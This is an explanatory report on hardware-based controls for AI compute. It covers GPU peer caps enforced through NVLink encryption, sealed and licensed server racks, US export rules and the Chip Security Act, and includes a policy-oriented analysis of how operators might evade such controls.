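Besides the private key described in the RAND case, each chip needs a certificate, a file that contains the matching public key and carries the manufacturer's signature. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. Two chips can then set up a link in five steps:

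1. They exchange certificates, and each checks the manufacturer's signature on the other's.
2. Each sends the other a random number to sign. Only a chip with the right private key can do this, so copying a certificate achieves nothing.
3. Each chip accepts or rejects the other as a peer.
4. The two agree on a secret key.
5. The sender encrypts every packet with this key and adds a tag calculated from the key and the contents. The receiver recalculates the tag and discards the packet if the two differ.

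A rule on permitted peers would act at the third step. Normally a device only has to prove that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. Under the rule, it would also need signed permission to join the group, and the other chip would not establish a key with a device that lacked this permission.

Chips usually agree on the key by Diffie-Hellman exchange. They share a large prime number p and another number g, neither of which is secret. The first chip picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The second picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Both can now calculate

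$$K = (g^b)^a \bmod p = (g^a)^b \bmod p$$

An eavesdropper who sees both messages can't feasibly work out K. The chips also sign the messages so a device between them can't substitute its own numbers.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this process for the link between a CPU and a GPU. The driver on the CPU and the firmware on the GPU open a session under SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices, and perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange. They then encrypt data with AES-GCM, a standard method that also produces the tags. Both ends keep a counter that increases with every message and affects the encryption. If an attacker records a valid message and resends it, the tag no longer matches because the receiver's counter has advanced.

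In Nvidia's sequence, attestation follows the key exchange, and the GPU can run programs only after attestation succeeds. A cap on peers would need a check before the key exchange. The white paper doesn't describe how two GPUs agree on an NVLink key, or whether each pair has its own key, so it is unclear how much of the firmware Nvidia would have to change.

### From Hopper to Vera Rubin

Nvidia has extended encryption from single GPUs to a whole rack over three generations.

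| | Hopper | Blackwell, eight-GPU servers | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
| CPU to GPU | encrypted | encrypted | encrypted |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | unencrypted | encrypted | encrypted |

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and four NVLink switches in a server to one customer's virtual machine. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, an attacker with physical access could read the NVLink traffic, and the design deliberately trades security for performance. The attacker would need an analyser for Nvidia's proprietary protocol and would probably have to modify the circuit board.

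Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits for NVLink that work at or near full speed, but customers had to wait for software that could use them. In another thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user complained that NVLink did not appear in a protected virtual machine with eight GPUs. A later reply confirmed that encrypted NVLink worked on eight B200s with version 590 of the driver. Nvidia can therefore activate link encryption after selling a chip if the chip already has the circuits.

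The older Blackwell racks are a harder case because their Grace CPUs don't support confidential computing, Nvidia's name for this kind of protection. Super Protocol (2026), a company that works with the technology, reports that Nvidia announced a version for these racks in October 2026. It is unclear whether that version encrypts NVLink across all 72 GPUs.

### Whether the switches can read the data

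A switch needs only a packet's destination to forward it, so GPUs could encrypt the contents so the switches can't read them. But the NVLink switches in Vera Rubin can also sum gradients, and a switch can't add numbers encrypted with AES-GCM. In confidential mode, either the switches must have the keys or the GPUs must do all the summing. Nvidia advertises both encryption and summing in the switches for the same rack but doesn't explain whether they work together.

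If the switches have encryption keys, a compromised switch could pass data to an outsider, so a peer cap has to cover the rack's 36 switch chips as well as its 72 GPUs. If the switches don't have keys, training loses the time saved by summing gradients in the switches. For a 70-billion-parameter model, summing the gradients inside the rack would then take about 0.18 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds at best when the switches do it.

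### Proving which parts belong together

Hopper's switches handle unencrypted data in Protected PCIe mode, so customers have to trust them as well as the GPUs. Nvidia therefore attests both. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia's technical article lists the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running program as attested, but not the NVLink switches. The outline of a talk by Nvidia's Nertney and Gilson (2026) on attesting the whole rack as one system does include the switches.

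They also mention the unsolved problem of tying separate parts together so that an attacker can't relay or substitute them. In a relay attack, a modified device forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and returns the genuine device's answer. In a substitution attack, someone swaps one part of the system for another.

To check a peer cap, the verifier needs evidence of how the parts are connected. Valid signed reports from 72 GPUs would prove that 72 genuine GPUs exist, but half of them could be in another building, and the rack could also contain other GPUs that sent no report. The switches' routing tables could provide some of the missing evidence if the switches signed them.

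### What encryption costs

In Nvidia's tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on a Blackwell server, confidential mode reduced inference throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but the average across the 14 tests was just over 96%. Nvidia also ran the tests without a software option that speeds up communication between GPUs. If that option doesn't work in confidential mode, operators who normally use it would lose more throughput.

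The published figures for training are worse. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services, found that training throughput on Blackwell fell by 18 to 32%, so the same run would need 22 to 47% more GPU time. For inference, the delay between tokens rose by about 1% to more than 100%, depending on the software. Nvidia promises "near-native performance" for Vera Rubin but gives no measurements.

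Encrypting NVLink alone might reduce performance much less. Nvidia attributes the loss in inference performance mainly to the extra work of sending instructions to the GPU and to slower transfers between CPU and GPU. A peer cap doesn't need to hide the customer's instructions from the host, so it could leave the instructions and transfers unencrypted if something else stopped GPUs from reaching unpermitted peers through the CPU.

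### Protecting the customer and restraining the customer

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says the technology is meant to let people run sensitive computations on public clouds. It guards against the host, meaning the cloud company, its administrators or anyone who has taken over its software. Nvidia offers versions for virtual machines, containers (packaged programs that share a machine) and whole servers. In the whole-server version, the customer controls all the software, and the building's owner is outside the protected area.

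A customer such as an AI company is trusted in all three versions, but a peer cap has to work even if the customer tries to get around it. The customer would still be entitled to keep its models and data secret, but it could not be the one to decide which GPUs may connect.

Confidential mode would give a permission check some protection. A GPU in this mode already has to withstand an attacker who controls the host's operating system, and it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The customer could not tamper with a check in that firmware, at least through software. But Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from the threats that confidential mode covers, and an operator who owns the rack could attempt either.

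Turning the technology into a peer cap would take four changes:

- The GPU would have to start in encrypted mode every time. At present, the administrator switches the mode on.
- An outside body would have to issue the permissions. Nvidia's certificates show that a GPU is genuine, and its attestation service checks that the system is in an approved state, but neither limits which genuine GPUs may form a group. The GPU would need the issuer's public key in a place that the operator can't overwrite.
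- Permissions would have to expire, like the renewable limits in the RAND case. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so the GPUs would need a further check while running.
- The GPU would have to refuse to communicate unencrypted if the check failed, on any link. It would also have to reject older firmware that lacked the check.

Expiry would also require the GPUs to replace their keys on a fixed schedule. AES-GCM needs a new key only when the 96-bit counter runs out, which would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages per second. Nvidia's software can replace keys sooner, but the customer can change the schedule.

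With these changes, encrypted NVLink could enforce the adjustable cap from the RAND case. The rack already has the encryption hardware, so most of the work would be in firmware and in setting up an issuer that governments and customers accept.

### A 73rd GPU tries to join

Today's Rubin rack has no slot for a 73rd GPU, so the example needs a larger NVLink domain, such as the eight-rack system that Nvidia has announced. Suppose that the issuer has approved 72 of its GPUs as group A. Each holds a signed permission that contains its own public key, the name of the group and an expiry date. An operator then tries to add GPU 73 from the next rack:

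1. GPU 73 sends its certificate to GPU 1, which finds Nvidia's signature valid.
2. GPU 73 signs a random number from GPU 1 and so proves that the certificate is its own.
3. GPU 1 requests a permission for group A. GPU 73 has none, so GPU 1 ends the exchange before they agree on a key.
4. The operator sets the switches to carry packets from GPU 73 anyway. GPU 1 discards them because their tags are wrong, and GPU 73 can't read any packets from the group.

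The operator could copy GPU 12's permission to GPU 73, but the permission contains GPU 12's public key, and GPU 73 doesn't have the matching private key.

Replacing a broken GPU is harder because its permission remains valid until it expires. If GPU 12 fails and the issuer approves GPU 73 in its place, both have valid permissions until then. An operator who falsely reported ten working GPUs as broken could therefore temporarily run a group of 82 instead of 72. The issuer could wait for the old permissions to expire before approving replacements, but with weekly permissions, an honest operator would be short of a GPU for up to seven days. The issuer could also ask for the broken GPU back before approving its replacement.

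The designer has to choose between one key for the group and one for each pair of GPUs. With a key for each pair, a group of 72 GPUs would need 2,556 keys, and each GPU would store 71 of them. A single group key is simpler, but anyone who stole it could admit any number of devices. GPUs sharing a key would also each need their own range of counter values, because AES-GCM becomes insecure if two messages use the same key and counter value.

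### Links between racks and UALink

The scale-out fabric would need its own peer check. There are several ways to encrypt its traffic, and they differ in which devices hold the keys.

| Method | Encrypts traffic between | Can switches on the way read the contents? | Where a peer check could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | neighbouring devices, such as a NIC and its leaf switch | yes, each switch decrypts and re-encrypts | at each port |
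| IPsec | two NICs | no | in the key exchange between the two ends |
| PSP | two NICs, with a key for each connection | no | in the separate software that hands out keys |
| Ultra Ethernet's security layer | NICs in a defined group | no | in the service that manages the group |

MACsec can help limit which devices connect to a network, but the switches have to keep the pods apart. IPsec and PSP protect data from one card to the other. Google developed PSP for data centres with very large numbers of connections. With PSP, a card can derive a connection's key from a master key when a packet arrives, instead of storing every key. Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI and scientific clusters, comes closest to a peer cap because its security layer already supports groups whose members share key material. A regulator could in principle run the service that admits members to these groups.

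The ConnectX-9 cards in the Vera Rubin rack can speed up IPsec and PSP encryption, and Nvidia lists securing traffic between GPUs as a use for both. The cards also support secure boot and attestation. But as with any limit in a NIC, an operator could avoid it by swapping in an ordinary card, unless the GPU rejected that card. The rack already supports TDISP, a standard that lets a protected virtual machine check a device before trusting it. A peer cap would need a similar check that the customer could not waive.

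UALink also has a security layer that can encrypt traffic between AI chips. A peer check could likewise run before the chips agree on a key. But every company that designs UALink chips would have to build in the check and recognise the same issuer, whereas Nvidia could act alone in adding it to NVLink.

### Relays and stolen keys

A chip that has passed the check can still decrypt the group's data and relay it to GPU 73 through the network card or the CPU, which a cap on NVLink alone doesn't cover. Each of those routes would need the same check or a low bandwidth cap.

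An operator could get around the cap more directly by stealing keys. Researchers have repeatedly used physical attacks to extract keys or protected data from confidential computing hardware. With GPU 12's private key, an operator could make another device pass as GPU 12. The issuer might notice if two devices with the same identity renewed their permissions, and could then refuse both, but an operator could avoid this by renewing once and copying the result to both devices. If each chip has its own key, the attacker must repeat the extraction for each false identity, though the bridge attack from the RAND case needs only one false identity per group.

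### Encryption hides traffic from inspectors

Some verification methods require reading the data that encryption hides. A network tap on an encrypted link would record only unreadable packets, so a verifier couldn't repeat the computation and compare the answers. The packets' sizes, timing and destinations usually remain visible, which is enough to check a bandwidth cap. The NVLink switches in Vera Rubin also report detailed statistics for each link, so a verifier could measure traffic inside the rack without reading it, provided the operator couldn't alter the reports.

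Confidential mode also removes other sources of evidence. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the customer is doing. If these include the bandwidth counters that Ansari's review suggested using for a bandwidth cap, today's chips could not combine confidential mode with the cap unless the firmware kept private access to the counters. The mode also restricts the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health, so an inspector would learn little from it. Nvidia has a development mode that keeps the encryption on and the counters readable, but the host could then use the counters to infer what the customer is doing.

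A verifier could ask for the keys, but having them would let it copy the customer's models and data. A less intrusive option is to give the keys only to a sealed machine that both sides have inspected. It would decrypt a sample of the traffic, check it against the operator's declaration and report only whether the two match. The machine would need its own permission to receive the keys, and the operator would have to trust that it can't send anything else out.

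## The sealed rack as a unit to attest and license

A peer cap that relies on encryption needs a separate permission for every GPU. A regulator could instead treat a whole rack as one device, with one identity and one licence. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, the register would then list 1,389 racks instead of 100,000 GPUs.

Racks are also harder to hide than chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 weighs about 1.4 tonnes, costs roughly $3 million and draws more than 100 kilowatts. It needs liquid cooling, which most ordinary server rooms lack. Only a few companies build such racks, and they sell each one as a single machine. But a rack is easy to take apart, because data centres have to be able to repair it.

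### Who builds a rack

A Vera Rubin rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, which slide in and out of the cabinet. The 100,000-GPU cluster has about 25,000 compute trays and 12,500 switch trays, so listing them in the register too would make it long again.

Nvidia designs the rack, but contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do most of the assembly. Analysts at J.P. Morgan reported in 2025 that Nvidia planned to deliver finished compute trays for the Vera Rubin generation, which would leave these companies to install the trays in cabinets. AMD designs the Helios rack and relies on partners to build it. It bought the rack builder ZT Systems in 2025 but sold its manufacturing business to Sanmina the same year.

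So the company that closes the finished rack is usually not Nvidia or AMD. Either that company would have to attach the seal and record the parts inside under a verifier's supervision, or the verifier would have to seal the rack later, at the data centre.

### Enclosures, rule-checking processors and interlocks

The most detailed plans for sealing AI hardware come from a project called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed enclosing each AI chip together with a small secure processor. The design has three main parts:

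- A secure enclosure detects attempts to open it, for example by measuring the electrical resistance of a fine mesh in its walls. If someone cuts the mesh, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.
- A guarantee processor checks whether the chip's work complies with agreed rules and signs the result. It accepts new rules only if enough of the authorised parties have signed them.
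- An interlock sits on the chip's data path. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through it, so it can block or encrypt traffic.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider enclosures around a tray, a rack or a whole data centre. They expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy because they don't have to fit one type of chip closely. They estimate that hardware built into the chips themselves would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development.

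A sealed rack is easier to cool than a sealed chip. An enclosure around a single chip may need a wall between the chip and its cooling plate, and on Nvidia's B200 that wall would have to conduct up to 1,200 watts. With a rack, the coolant pipes could pass through the cabinet wall, or coolant could circulate inside the enclosure and release its heat through a heat exchanger at the boundary.

Sealing the rack also reduces the amount of traffic that interlocks must handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, compared with 0.5% for the PCIe traffic that leads to the wider network. In a sealed rack, NVLink traffic never leaves the enclosure, so only the network cards' traffic would have to pass through interlocks. In the Vera Rubin rack, those cards carry less than a sixth as much data as the NVLink fabric.

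However, a processor at the edge of the rack can't observe the work inside. It could enforce a limit on uplinks, the rack's connections to the outside, but it couldn't count the GPUs' operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing a guarantee processor in an unused drive slot of a compute tray, where it might read the GPUs' memory directly. They warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify what the processor reads, and that Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks this access.

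With a larger enclosure, a single failure also affects more GPUs. An attacker who defeats one rack enclosure gains 72, and a false alarm in a self-destruct system could destroy 72. One option in the 2025 report would suit racks better. The enclosure derives a secret key from the electrical properties of its own walls, so opening it destroys the key but not the GPUs. The rack could then no longer prove its identity, but an authorised technician could restore it after a repair.

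It is uncertain how well a sealed rack would withstand a determined operator. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic hardware, and they think state attackers can probably break the best current enclosures. A rack full of GPUs and coolant pipes has far more surface to protect, but it also allows a larger budget for protection. Petrie and Aarne consider an extra cost of 1 to 2% acceptable in typical cases, which is $30,000 to $60,000 on a $3 million rack.

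### A rack licence, step by step

No regulator issues licences for individual racks in this way. A scheme could work as follows, and parts of the first two steps already exist:

1. **Inventory (partly exists).** The assembler records the certificate and slot of every GPU, CPU, switch chip and network card. Nvidia's GPUs already have certificates, and Dell sells servers with a signed list of their components. A complete list for a rack would extend this practice.
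2. **Rack identity (in development).** A controller inside the seal asks each part to sign a fresh random number, compares the answers with the inventory and signs a summary of the whole rack. Nertney and Gilson describe Nvidia's work on attesting a rack as one system. Besides the difficulty of tying the parts together, they report inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.
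3. **Licence (proposal).** The regulator signs a file that contains the rack's identity, an expiry date and the permitted uplinks, including their maximum speed.
4. **Start-up (proposal).** The interlocks check the signature and open only the listed uplinks.
5. **Renewal (proposal).** Before the licence expires, the rack sends a new signed report on its parts and its seal, and the regulator returns a new licence.
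6. **Lapse (proposal).** If no new licence arrives, the interlocks close the uplinks to other racks.

The summary in the second step could be a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. If cᵢ stands for the certificate and slot of part i, and the rack has n parts, the identity is

$$R = H(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n)$$

The third step resembles a procedure that Petrie and Aarne propose for forming clusters. Each guarantee processor sends an outside body a request for permission to send data to a list of other devices. The body replies with an approval certificate and the recipients' public keys, and can attach limits on bandwidth or time. If each rack counted as one device, the 100,000-GPU cluster would need approvals for 1,389 senders instead of 100,000.

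As one option for the last step, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless it is updated regularly, such as every three months. They recognise that a regulator could use this to force ever stricter rules on owners. To protect against this, owners could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size.

The natural basic rule is that a rack without a current licence can run only as a cluster of one. It would lose its fast connections to other racks but keep a slow one, so it could still run a model that answers users' questions. An operator who missed a renewal through an administrative error would lose much less than if all 72 GPUs stopped. A training run across many racks would still halt, so the licence would need a warning period long enough for the operator to save the work.

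### What repairs do to the seal

Meta's experience with Llama 3.1 405B gives a rough idea of how often GPUs fail. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions on 16,384 H100s and traced about half of them to the GPUs or their memory. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have about six such faults a year. The H100s were in a different kind of server, so the rate for a rack may differ. Meta could also clear some faults without replacing anything. If half required a new GPU, each rack would need about three a year, and the 100,000-GPU cluster would need about 11 a day.

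| Repair | Effect on a cabinet seal | Effect on the rack identity |
|---|---|---|
| New cable or optical module outside the cabinet | none | none, if the device at the other end stays the same |
| New compute tray | broken | changes for four GPUs, two CPUs and their network cards |
| New switch tray | broken | changes for four switch chips |
| New power supply or coolant part inside the cabinet | broken | none, unless the inventory includes it |
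| Firmware update | none | none, but the regulator has to approve the new version |

Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin trays for quick replacement and says the rack can keep running while a technician swaps a switch tray. A cabinet seal would remove much of this convenience, because someone would have to witness the work and reseal the cabinet. The operator could save up repairs for a monthly visit, but racks would run with missing GPUs until then.

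Alternatively, the assembler could build in spares and never open the rack. Petrie and Aarne note that this is easier in an NVL72, where switches connect all the GPUs, than in Google's torus, where a failed chip disrupts the routes through it. At three failures a year, a permanently sealed rack would lose 12 of its 72 GPUs in four years. That is a large loss for such an expensive machine, though operators might accept it for a small number of racks under an international agreement.

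Sealing trays individually would simplify repairs. A technician could replace a sealed tray without opening it, and the regulator would update only that tray's entry in the rack identity. But NVLink traffic would then leave the sealed area on its way to the switches, so it would need encryption again.

If every GPU replacement took out a whole tray, the cluster would discard about 4,000 trays a year, most with three working GPUs. Those trays could fill more than 200 unlicensed racks, which would have no interlocks because the interlocks are part of the licensed cabinets. To prevent this, the regulator would have to track every removed tray until someone repaired or destroyed it, or each GPU would need a check that stopped it from working outside a licensed rack. Adding that check would require the chip-level changes that a rack licence was supposed to avoid.

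### How export law treats a rack

US export law already covers complete systems, but it classifies them by the chips inside. The controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in 2022 cover advanced chips under entry 3A090, and computers and electronic assemblies containing them under entry 4A090. A compute tray therefore falls under 4A090 even without a cabinet. A switch tray contains no AI chips, so it would not be covered on that basis. The classification does not depend on how many chips a system connects or how fast its links are.

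A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does add up computing power. It targets companies that rent chips in data centres abroad and are based, or have a parent company, in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with a total processing performance above 12 million. The total can include several data centres if they share computing resources or workloads.

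The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 H100s. A Vera Rubin rack scores about 4.6 million at its 16-bit speed, so three racks would exceed the threshold. But the score normally uses whichever precision gives the highest result, and Nvidia has advertised 3.6 million trillion 4-bit operations per second for the rack. Multiplying that by four bits gives a score of 14.4 million, so a single rack might exceed the threshold.

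The rule also applies after delivery. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule places obligations on data centre operators, including those outside the United States. An operator may need permission if it starts renting installed racks to restricted customers. The rule comes closer to licensing the use of a rack than earlier export rules did, but it relies on customer records and doesn't require the hardware to enforce anything.

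### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a pending US bill, would require security features in exported AI hardware. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that can show whether an exported product has gone to a prohibited destination. The requirement would cover the export-control entries for chips and computers, so it would apply to complete racks.

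Permitted mechanisms include on-site inventories, signed statements from a trusted company and location checks that measure how quickly a device answers a known server. If an operator relies on statements from an American company, that company must keep secure control of the products and carry out or directly supervise repairs. Such a company would be well placed to maintain a cabinet seal.

Huizenga's version would not create a rack licence. It exempts switch chips that mainly route network traffic, and it does not apply to products in the United States. It also does not direct the Commerce Department to require features that may hinder a product's functions, such as a kill switch. Closing a rack's uplinks when its licence expires would probably count as such a feature. The department could later require stronger mechanisms, but only after another assessment.

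Eastland reported in early December (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*) that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill. Eastland's sources said the act had changed little, but its final wording could still differ from the June amendment.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March version called for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would give operators time to move equipment. Rehman has no legal training, but the June amendment also uses the word "periodic". Signed reports would help because an operator could borrow a tray to fill an empty slot before an inspection but could not make it sign with the missing tray's keys.

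### Rack size, uplinks and the power of vendors

One Vera Rubin rack could already repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training stage in just over a year, and each new generation will shorten that time. A licence would therefore have to specify computing power and memory as well as the number of racks. Nvidia also plans NVLink domains that span eight racks, and a seal on one cabinet would enclose only part of such a domain.

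The uplinks are a more serious difficulty, because licensing whole racks reduces the number of licences but not the number of connections through which data can leave. Each Vera Rubin rack has 144 network ports of 800 Gb/s, plus the connections of its 18 DPUs. The 100,000-GPU cluster therefore has about 225,000 external connections to control, more than twice the number of GPUs.

One open port is enough to undermine a bandwidth cap, because in 2.8 seconds it could carry the data a rack sends to sum the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model, about 280 GB. A rack under a strict cap has no use for 144 fast ports, so a manufacturer could build it with one slow port instead. That rack would be a different product, much better suited to inference than to large training runs.

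Rack licences would also give vendors more power over their customers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already reports on GPUs in customers' data centres. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on each server that reads data without changing settings and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact.

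Fleet Intelligence was initially optional for customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require the tool at non-US neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about six weeks of Vera Rubin production. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

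This shows that a dominant vendor can impose reporting on some customers before a law requires it. A rack licence would go further, because the company that certified spare parts could decide who may repair a rack and at what price. If Nvidia also ran the licensing service, it could disconnect a foreign customer's cluster over a commercial dispute or on an order from the US government.

Petrie and colleagues would divide this power by requiring several parties to sign every rule change, and by never letting the hardware send information without the owner's review. Petrie and Aarne add that a device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. These measures would limit what one government or company could do through the licence, but they would not help a customer who could buy certified replacement trays only from the vendor.
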